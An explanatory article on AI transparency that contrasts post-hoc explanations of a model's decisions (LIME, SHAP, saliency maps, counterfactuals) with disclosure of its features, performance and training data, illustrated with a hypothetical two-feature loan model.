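# Explaining a Complex Model's Decisions versus Disclosing Its Features, Performance and Training Data

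## Two ways to make a model transparent, and who needs them

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means that information about an AI system is available to the people who have a stake in it. This is close to the definition in *AI in Financial Services* (2021), a report from The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. People use the word for at least two kinds of information. One is an account of how a model reached a particular output. The other is a set of facts about the model: what information it takes in, how well it performs and what data its developers trained it on.

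A model here is a calculation that turns information about a case into an output such as a score, a label or a piece of text. Each piece of input information, such as income or blood pressure, is called a feature. In machine learning, developers choose a general form for the calculation, with many adjustable numbers, and run a program over past cases whose outcomes they know. The program adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit those outcomes well. This process is called training, and the past cases are the training data.

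Some trained models are small enough for a person to follow from input to output, but complex models have too many interacting parts. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a complex model that a bank uses to screen about 4.2 million transactions a day for fraud. The model runs 87 features through 250 decision trees and adds up the results to get one score. Each tree is a branching series of at most six questions, so a patient person could follow any one of them, but not the combined result of all 250.

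People usually call such a model a "black box". Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the term applies both when an observer has no access to the model's internals and when the observer has full access but can't make sense of them. Publishing the fraud model's code would make it accessible, but the model would still be just as complex.

### Explanation and disclosure

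An explanation answers the question "why this output?" For a complex model it usually has to come from a separate method, which someone applies after training, and it is then a post-hoc explanation. Many of these methods build a simpler model that imitates the complex one, either everywhere or only in the neighbourhood of one case. Mittelstadt complains that researchers often call the imitation itself "the explanation". He would treat it as a tool from which a person can derive statements about the original. The complaint has practical weight, because an imitation can be wrong. An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model actually computed, and a post-hoc explanation can be clear, plausible and unfaithful all at once. (Developers can avoid the problem by building an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough to follow throughout.)

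Disclosure has a different purpose, which is to show what a model is and how far anyone can rely on it. A bank can publish its model's features, its error rate and the source of its training data without making the model's inner workings any clearer. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, call documentation of this kind "a second strand of transparency" alongside explanation methods. Their examples include the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, a short document on a trained model's intended use, test results and limits.

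Mittelstadt's chapter contains the closest published match to this division. He puts "how does the model function?" and "how was this output produced?" under interpretability, and "how was the system designed and tested?" and "how is it governed?" under transparency. His "transparency" therefore covers only the disclosure half, broadened to include the institutions around the model. Larsson and Heintz use "transparency" for the whole field and describe explainability as a narrower, "model-close" strand within it. Readers of this literature have to check which meaning an author intends.

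The two kinds of information tend to appear in separate documents. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared model cards with ethics guidelines and found nothing about explainability in any of the cards it examined. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes bringing the two together. Each explanation would come with information about its validity and robustness and instructions for interpreting it, because the output of an explanation method alone often does not mean what a layperson would think it means.

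### A loan model with two features

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model with two yes/no features: whether an applicant has low savings, and whether the applicant has ever missed a payment. The model's score is the chance, in per cent, that the applicant will repay. The bank approves a loan at a score of 75 or more.

| Low savings | Missed payment | Score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
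| No | No | 90 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 80 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 70 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 20 | Refuse |

All four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the two features are independent, and knowing that someone has low savings doesn't help predict whether they have missed a payment. The scores are accurate, so out of every hundred applicants who score 20, twenty would repay. The rest of the discussion follows an applicant who has both low savings and a missed payment, scores 20, and is refused.

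The model is tiny, but its two features interact. Low savings take 10 points off the score of someone who has always paid on time, and 50 points off the score of someone who has not. A missed payment takes off 20 points, or 60 if savings are also low. So even when people can see the whole model, the question "how much did my savings count?" has no single obvious answer. Real models have the same difficulty, and their tables are too large to draw. If the fraud model's 87 features were all yes/no, its table would need 2<sup>87</sup> rows, more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

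The refused applicant has a letter from the bank but no table. They would learn from an explanation how low savings and a missed payment led to a score of 20. They would learn from a disclosure that the model uses only those two features, how accurate its scores are, and which past loans the bank trained it on. They need the explanation to understand why they were refused and the disclosure to judge whether the bank's scores are any good.

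### Two published classifications

In their Turing Institute report, Ostmann and Dorobantu divide the information people might want about an AI system into system logic information, which concerns its inner workings, and process information, which concerns its design, development and deployment, including data management, performance assessments and staff training. They combine this with a second distinction, between stakeholders inside the firm that uses the system and those outside it, such as customers and regulators. A bank might give its own risk team both kinds of information and its customers very little of either.

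System logic corresponds to explanation and process information to disclosure, except for the list of features. PyKale's *Machine learning transparency*, a course page that restates the framework, lists three kinds of system logic information: the input variables, how the system turns inputs into outputs, and the conditions under which it would give a particular output. This makes the list of features part of system logic, whereas Mittelstadt places it in the documentation of datasets. There is a good case for counting it as disclosure. The loan bank could publish the words "savings" and "missed payments" even if nobody knew how the model combines them. It would also be possible to publish the fraud model's 87 features, though nobody can follow how they work together.

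The second classification comes from guidance for organisations on explaining AI-assisted decisions to the people they affect. The Turing Institute wrote the guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sets out six types of explanation, which the table below applies to the refused applicant.

| Type of explanation | What it covers | In the loan case |
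|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons that led to a decision | How the two features produced a score of 20 |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The team at the bank that reviews refusals |
| Data | What data went into the decision and into training | The applicant's savings and payment record; the past loans |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | Whether a similar applicant of another ethnicity would get the same result |
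| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often the scores come true |
| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | What a refusal means for the applicant |

Only the rationale type explains why the model produced a particular output. The data type and the safety and performance type are mostly disclosure, and so is much of the fairness type. The responsibility type concerns the people around the model, and the impact type concerns the consequences of using it. The ICO and the Institute also split every type into a process-based part, which shows that the organisation followed good practice, and an outcome-based part, which deals with the particular decision. For the data type, the process-based part would describe how the bank collected and checked its data on past loans, and the outcome-based part would give the applicant the entries about them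 that the model used.

That last item is useful to the applicant even without a rationale. If the missed payment on file belongs to somebody else, the applicant could spot the mistake and challenge the refusal without knowing how the model weighs missed payments. But because the guidance applies the word "explanation" to all six types, a bank could send a customer its test results, call them an explanation, and never say why it turned the customer down. The ICO does allow organisations to choose among the types according to the decision and the audience. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is also advice, not a statutory code, and its front page carries a notice that the text is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

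### What different readers want to know

The three parties closest to a model are the provider, who builds it; the deployer, who uses it; and the affected person, who is subject to decisions it helps make. Auditors, regulators and the public are further removed. Published lists group these parties differently. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts five classes (users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators), while the technical standard IEEE P7001, as summarised in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), lists bystanders, accident investigators and expert witnesses separately.

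According to the ICO, a person who has been refused something can use an explanation to challenge the decision if the reasoning looks flawed, or to change something and get a better result next time. In some circumstances they have a legal right to an explanation. But people ask about much more than reasons when they have the chance. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people, most of them job-seekers, employment counsellors and retirees. Each heard about one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for older people, and had to decide whether it should be used. They could ask whatever they liked, and a researcher answered.

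The participants asked 388 questions in the four main categories: 187 about the system's specifications, 89 about its use in practice, 69 about the context of its introduction and 43 about its data. Fifty-one questions concerned errors, limitations and reliability. Thirty-one were about which features the system considers. Nearly all of these concerned the employment algorithm, and most came before the researchers handed out a list of sample questions. Most questions about training data came after the list. Only six questions were about how the system would handle a specific case, but this may be because nobody in the study had received a decision. The participants were judging whether a system should be introduced, so they naturally asked what it was and how far to trust it, whereas a refused loan applicant starts with a specific decision.

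A deployer needs to know when to overrule the model. At the bank with the fraud system, analysts review flagged transactions and want explanations in terms of features so that they can correct false alarms quickly. A loan officer would want much the same, along with a reason to give the applicant. The European Union's AI Act requires information that enables deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A deployer who is still deciding which model to buy, however, has different questions. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI: 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Each picked the three most useful forms of transparency for a given situation. Among the builders, 56% picked at least one item about governance, such as audits, benchmarks or training data, when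 judging a chatbot's answer to an everyday query, and 77% did so when choosing between models.

Auditors and regulators want evidence they can check later. In the fraud case, they want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct any decision to block a payment. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) also associates them with demands for rigorous documentation of compliance. They need explanations too, at least to test whether the model works as documented. Mittelstadt adds that nobody can compute an explanation of the refusal afterwards if the bank keeps no record of what went into the model. An auditor of the loan model would therefore ask for the applicant's recorded inputs and score, and for results across all four kinds of applicant.

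The public wants to know whether the bank should use such a model at all and who checks it, rather than why it made a particular decision. Answering these questions mainly requires disclosure, but disclosure may not reach the public. Smith and colleagues found that 32% of end-users had heard of model cards, while 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers had. Only 28% of end-users thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. These figures reflect perceptions and concern chatbots and similar tools, so they apply only loosely to loans. All three groups rated each of the 13 forms of transparency as important, and they differed far more over which forms they believed were available.

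One person can move between these roles. In the interview study reported in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. The stakes also affect what people want to know. When Smith and colleagues moved end-users from an everyday query to one about health, the share who wanted to know the limits of the tool's intended use rose from 12% to 44%.

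A firm may also have reasons to disclose less to some readers than to others. PyKale's course page cites trade secrets, personal data in the training set and the risk that people will game the system. For example, publishing the fraud model's 87 features would help thieves avoid detection. The firm could show a regulator the list in confidence without that danger, and still tell customers how often the model blocks legitimate payments.

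## Scoring how much each feature counted in a decision

The refused loan applicant may want to know how much low savings and the missed payment each counted against them. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number representing its share in one particular output. Most of these methods are additive, meaning that the shares plus a starting score equal or approximately equal the model's score. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, work on any model that accepts queries, because they need only its inputs and outputs.

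### LIME: a linear model near one case

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it on the reasoning that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the input. For a text, the program deletes random words. For a photo, it greys out random patches.
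2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight the copies by closeness. A copy that resembles the original gets a high weight, and the weight falls off quickly with distance.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, meaning a starting score plus one number for each word or patch that is present. The program picks the numbers that make the weighted squared errors as small as possible. A cap on how many words can appear, such as six or ten, keeps the result readable.

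LIME gives the fitted numbers as its explanation. The loan model has only four possible inputs, so LIME can query it on all of them. If LIME weights the four equally, low savings gets −30 and the missed payment −40. If it gives almost no weight to the applicant with neither problem, who least resembles the refused one, the numbers become −50 and −60. Both fits are correct, and they differ only in how quickly the weights fall as applicants become less like the refused one. The user has to choose that rate.

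The equal-weight version also gives the refused applicant a score of 30 instead of the real 20, because no linear model can match all four scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits.

### SHAP: averaging over every order

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The method uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the person's score and the model's average score.

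The loan applicant's score is 20, which is 45 points below the average of 65 over all applicants. Suppose the bank reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Applicants with low savings score 50 on average, so revealing the savings first takes off 15 points, and revealing the missed payment then takes off another 30. In the other order, the missed payment lowers the expected score to 45, a loss of 20, and the savings then take off 25. SHAP averages the two orders. Low savings get (−15 − 25) / 2 = −20, and the missed payment gets (−30 − 20) / 2 = −25. Together they add up to −45, the full gap.

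With more features there are more orders, and the general formula is:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

φ<sub>i</sub> is the attribution of feature i, and n is the number of features. S is any set of features that leaves out i, s is its size, and Σ sums over all such sets. v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have this person's values and the others vary. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that average from revealing feature i after those in S. An exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1), and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the loan case the fraction is always one half.

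The two features interact, and the final numbers conceal it. On their own, low savings take off 15 points and a missed payment 20, which makes 35. The remaining 10 points arise only because the applicant has both problems, and SHAP gives 5 of them to each feature. An applicant who reads "low savings: −20" may well suppose that better savings would add 20 points. In fact they would add 50, and clearing the missed payment would add 60, not 25. (Some variants of SHAP report interactions separately, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* notes.)

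Much of SHAP's standing comes from a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive attribution has three properties together: the shares and the starting score add up to the model's output; a feature missing from the input gets zero; and a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME with its usual settings can break the first and third. But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen how to define v(S), the model's score when only the features in S are known.

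Shapley numbers can rarely be calculated exactly when a model has many features. For each of the fraud model's 87 features, the formula covers 2<sup>86</sup> sets of the other features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore samples the sets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. Its weights are chosen so that the result approximates the Shapley numbers.

### The comparison group and impossible applicants

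To compute v(S), a program has to fill in the unknown features from somewhere. The worked example drew them from all applicants. A bank could just as well compare the refused applicant with people it approved, or with everyone it refused, and get quite different explanations of the same score:

| Comparison group | Average score | Low savings | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 65 | −20 | −25 | −45 |
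| Approved applicants | 85 | −15 | −50 | −65 |
| Refused applicants | 45 | −25 | 0 | −25 |

Every row is correct. This applicant differs from approved applicants mainly in having missed a payment, which none of them has done. Refused applicants have all missed one, so the missed payment explains nothing when the applicant is compared with them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that anyone who reports attributions should also state the comparison used. A bank that reported only the numbers could choose the row that suited it.

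Filling in the unknown features also creates people who don't exist. If a program keeps an applicant's age of 20 and draws years of employment from the whole population, it may ask the model about a 20-year-old with 30 years in work. The developer had no such person in the training data, so the model's score there could be almost anything, yet it enters the average. A program can avoid this by drawing only realistic combinations, but then a feature that the model ignores can receive a share merely because it goes together with one that the model uses. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, as they are in the loan example. (Dependence on unrealistic inputs also gives a dishonest provider room to manipulate explanations, a matter for the later discussion of checking.)

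Tests of attribution methods have the same weakness. In a common test, the tester replaces the features that a method ranks highest with something else, such as black pixels, noise or plausible content, and measures how far the model's score drops. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods in such tests is highly sensitive to the replacement used. A claim that one method is the most faithful may therefore reflect the tester's choice of replacement.

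### Heat maps for images

For an image, the features are usually pixels, and their scores are shown as a heat map over the image. Many heat maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map.

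*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps, which often look convincing, depend on the model at all. In one test, the researchers replaced the numbers the network had learned with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after the researchers had scrambled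 several blocks of layers, though the signs of the pixel scores had changed almost at once.

Later work weakened both verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that maps made from random noise easily score well, because noise also changes whenever the network does. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a map is good, and a failure may come partly from the choice of images.

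Medical imaging has supplied more practical tests. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark in which all seven heat-map methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration used synthetic mammograms, so they knew exactly where each lesion was. When they varied the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the heat maps shifted noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable, though one of their examples is a large rotation of 50 degrees. The hottest areas in Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions much better than those in Eigen CAM's. That makes Ablation CAM's maps more plausible to a radiologist, but they may not be more faithful to how the model reached its decision. If a model detects a lesion from some artefact at the edge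 of the image, a faithful map would have to highlight the edge.

### When two methods disagree

Someone who doubts an attribution can compare it with the result of a second method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree, meaning that the methods gave different top features, a different order or opposite signs. They didn't expect the scores to match, because LIME and SHAP measure different things.

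The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On one, which described criminal defendants by seven features each, they trained a neural network to predict a risk label. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked some defendants' features in roughly opposite order. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with twenty features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. Disagreement also tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for simple models. On photos, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost nothing in common at the level of single pixels.

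Some more recent results are more encouraging. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features. The order differed, and LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same feature first across 27 models of wine quality on nearly every test input. SHAP's top feature varied more from model to model, and neither method always got the direction of change right. The wine data are fairly simple, and LIME may find less agreement where several features carry the same information. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which models of different types make the same predictions but receive different attributions.

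Some of the variation is noise. LIME and KernelSHAP both sample at random, so running either twice on the same case gives slightly different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this noise and compared it with the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands. The age bands flipped between 0.8% and 5.8% of predictions, but they materially changed the SHAP attributions in a large majority of cases. The order of the features barely changed. Rerunning LIME disturbed the order more than the age bands did, so an applicant given a LIME ranking has good reason to ask how many times the bank ran it.

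The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the loan model, LIME can give −30 and −40 where SHAP gives −20 and −25, with both sets of scores calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey therefore regard "which explanation is correct?" as usually a badly posed question, because methods with different assumptions compute different quantities. Their point is mathematically fair, but it doesn't help a loan officer who needs one reason to put in a letter. The officer can't simply pick the best method either, because no method was best in every setting in the *AGOP-IxG* (2026) benchmark. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements, in 86% of the answers they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how.

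### What an attribution can reveal about the model

People mostly want an attribution in order to predict something else, such as whether higher savings would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models the popular methods give no guarantee of an answer. The loan example is too small for their theorem, but it shows the mechanism. Below is a second model that another bank might use:

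| Applicant | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 90 | 70 |
| Low savings only | 80 | 90 |
| Missed payment only | 70 | 80 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

SHAP can give the same explanation for two models that score people differently. The average score is 65 in both models here, and in both, SHAP gives the applicant with low savings and a missed payment −20 for savings and −25 for the missed payment. With a pass mark of 75, though, better savings alone would get that applicant a loan under the second model but not the first. In the second model, low savings even raise the scores of people who have always paid on time.

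The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the gap between the output and the baseline average. Linear means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously, or at least takes many distinct values, around the case, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user is asking about. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends elsewhere, as moderately sized neural networks can. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution and tries to tell apart two behaviours, such as "the score rises with savings" and "the score falls with savings", has no guarantee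 of doing better than a coin toss. The proof shows that the model can be bent away from the applicant to give the attribution any chosen value, without changing how the model behaves near the applicant.

The theorem covers the worst case over every model in the class, so it doesn't show that any particular attribution is misleading. Attributions still recover the behaviour of linear models exactly, and plain gradients are still reliable for very small changes. Anyone with access to the model can also test a feature directly by changing it and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to check ten pixels for a hidden influence, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real influences found. Their calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

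The failures the theorem describes might not arise in models trained in the ordinary way, so the paper also reports experiments with ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. The experiments tested whether attribution scores could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, but the results suggest that the failures are not limited to contrived examples.

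*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker standard. If a reader knows only the type of model a bank uses and its output for one person, many different models would fit. An explanation of that output is informative if it rules out some of the ways those models could treat a sample of other people. Even by this standard, no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP becomes informative once the reader knows a limit on the depth. Gradients are uninformative about smooth functions in general but informative about those whose slope can't change quickly. The SHAP results assume tabular data spread over a continuous range, and exact SHAP values that fill in each unknown feature without regard to the known ones. They don't cover text or images.

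In the loan example, an explanation can show the applicant that they would have got the loan without the missed payment. Suppose they know that the model has two yes/no features, that the four kinds of applicant are equally common and that scores run from 0 to 100. From the average score of 65, their own score of 20 and the two attributions, they can work out that someone with low savings and no missed payment must score at least 75, which is enough for the loan. They can't tell whether better savings alone would have been enough, because an applicant with a missed payment but without low savings could score anywhere from 65 to 90.

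For larger models, the theorem guarantees much less. The bank's fraud model adds up 250 trees of at most six questions each, so one could rewrite it as a single tree at most 1,500 questions deep. Because that tree's depth is limited, SHAP formally counts as informative about the model, but it could provide very little information. Günther and colleagues leave how much it provides to future work. They call informativeness necessary but not sufficient, and suggest that providers add facts about how simple or stable the model is, an idea behind the explanation cards described later.

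### Finding faults in a model

Günther and colleagues say that uninformative explanations can still be a helpful heuristic for exploring data and debugging, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. The classic evidence comes from the original LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection, but LIME showed it relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On new web pages about the two subjects, accuracy dropped to 57.3%. When the researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

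Test accuracy alone would have favoured the worse classifier, but people recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, could usually pick the better one after reading explanations of a few posts. In another experiment, similar recruits chose words to delete over three rounds, taking just under 11 minutes in total. The resulting classifiers did much better on new pages.

The same paper describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The researchers had deliberately trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's heat maps, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The fault was unusually obvious, and no comparison group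 looked at the photos twice without the heat maps, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

The impossibility results don't contradict these successes. LIME isn't a complete method in the theorem's sense, and the developers treated its output as a lead to follow up. If a map highlights snow, a developer can paste a husky onto a snowy background and see what the classifier does. A map that highlights nothing suspicious is less useful, because a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the output. Unlike the developer, the refused loan applicant can't rerun the model, so they have to take the scores of −20 and −25 on trust.

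## Telling people what would have changed the decision

The refused applicant can't rerun the bank's model, but the bank can rerun it and tell them, "If you had never missed a payment, we would have approved your loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that people should get one for any automated decision, favorable or not. In the paper's example, a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and adds that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

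Wachter and colleagues started from the reasons people might want an explanation, which were to understand the decision, contest it, or learn how to get a better result next time. None of these requires explaining how the model works internally, and the researchers doubted that anyone could explain that to a layperson. Advanced networks already had more than ten million adjustable numbers, while human working memory holds about seven items. Firms also had reasons to keep the workings secret. A counterfactual largely avoids both problems because it describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant and reveals little else.

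### Searching for the nearest approval

Many different changes might turn a refusal into an approval, and most of them would be useless to hear about. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest. A program starts from the person's data, x, and searches for an altered version, x′, that solves this problem:

arg min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here f is the model and y′ is the output the person would like, such as a passing score. The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for x′ and y′. The second, d(x, x′), is the distance between the real data x and the altered data x′. "Arg min" means the x′ that makes the total as small as possible. The weight λ sets how much the gap counts compared with the distance, and the program keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to y′.

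Training a model is a similar problem with the roles reversed. Here the model's numbers stay fixed and the program adjusts the data, so the same software can do both jobs. (The box stays closed only for the applicant. The bank usually needs access to the model's internals to run the search efficiently.)

The answer depends heavily on how the bank defines distance, since someone has to decide whether £1,000 of income is a bigger change than a year of age. Wachter and colleagues suggest this definition as a first choice:

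d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

The program divides the size of the change in each feature k by that feature's median absolute deviation, MAD<sub>k</sub>, which measures how much people normally differ on it. If half of all applicants earn within £8,000 of the median income, a change of £8,000 counts as 1. Adding up these scaled changes, rather than their squares, tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation is short.

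The researchers compared definitions of distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For each student, they looked for changes that would have led to an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance produced impossible earlier grade averages, 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the definition above, the earlier grades stayed the same, and an LSAT score of 34.9 instead of 18.3 would have been enough for the first student.

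For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged. So, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged can't show that the feature was irrelevant.

The loan model has only yes/no features, so the distance can simply be the number of features changed. The bank has three alternatives to try for the applicant with low savings and a missed payment:

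| Change to the applicant's data | Features changed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better savings | 1 | 70 | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 1 | 80 | Approve |
| Both | 2 | 90 | Approve |

The nearest approval is the applicant without the missed payment, but the bank has to choose the target carefully. If it enters its pass mark of 75 as y′, the formula can't separate the first two rows, because 70 and 80 both miss the target by 5 and squaring removes the sign. The formula works with a target of 80. It gives λ × 60² for leaving the data alone and 1 for removing the missed payment, so the program selects the removal as soon as λ exceeds 1/3,600. A simpler solution is to accept any score of 75 or more.

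SHAP gave this applicant −20 for low savings and −25 for the missed payment, which makes them look about equally important. The counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payment, but that better savings alone would not have been enough. Both explanations are correct, but SHAP only divides up the score, while the counterfactual also depends on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 70, either change would have been enough, and at 85 the applicant would have needed both.

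The counterfactual is also incomplete because it doesn't mention savings. Low savings take 50 points off the score of anyone who has missed a payment, but an applicant who reads only the counterfactual could easily conclude that savings don't matter to the bank.

### When a correct answer is poor advice

The loan model's second feature is whether the applicant has *ever* missed a payment. If the record is accurate, nothing the applicant does will change it, and with a missed payment the highest possible score is 70. The counterfactual helps this applicant understand the refusal, but doesn't show them how to get a loan next time. A bank could set its program to treat such features as fixed and search only the others. In this case the search would find no change that leads to approval, and the applicant would be better off knowing that than saving for two years in the hope of getting the loan.

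The same counterfactual is much more useful if the record is wrong. An applicant who has never missed a payment would learn from it which entry to dispute and that correcting it would get them the loan. Wachter and colleagues let the program change each feature independently of the others with this use in mind, because a clerical error affects only one entry.

Changing one thing about a person's life usually changes others too. In a second experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. According to one of the resulting counterfactuals, a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her serum insulin level had been 154.3. She can't set her insulin to a chosen number, and anything she did to change it would probably affect other measurements. The researchers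 accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from a causal model, which represents how one thing affects another. But they consider such models too difficult to build and explain to require them of every firm, and they offer their own method to show how much can be done without them.

Many counterfactuals can be true at once. If the fraud model's 87 features were all yes/no, there would be 105,995 ways of changing exactly three of them, and several might unblock the same payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, which the program can produce by starting its search from different random points. They say the choice of set should depend on the circumstances, such as what the person can change and what the law requires. The bank would normally choose, and it could pick the counterfactual least awkward for itself. It might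 tell one applicant about their income and another about their postcode, even though the model used both features in each decision.

Applicants also read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it all, and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good as exactly $14,000, and that the advice will still hold when her age and income have changed. The counterfactual guarantees neither, because it applies only to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of exactly $14,000.

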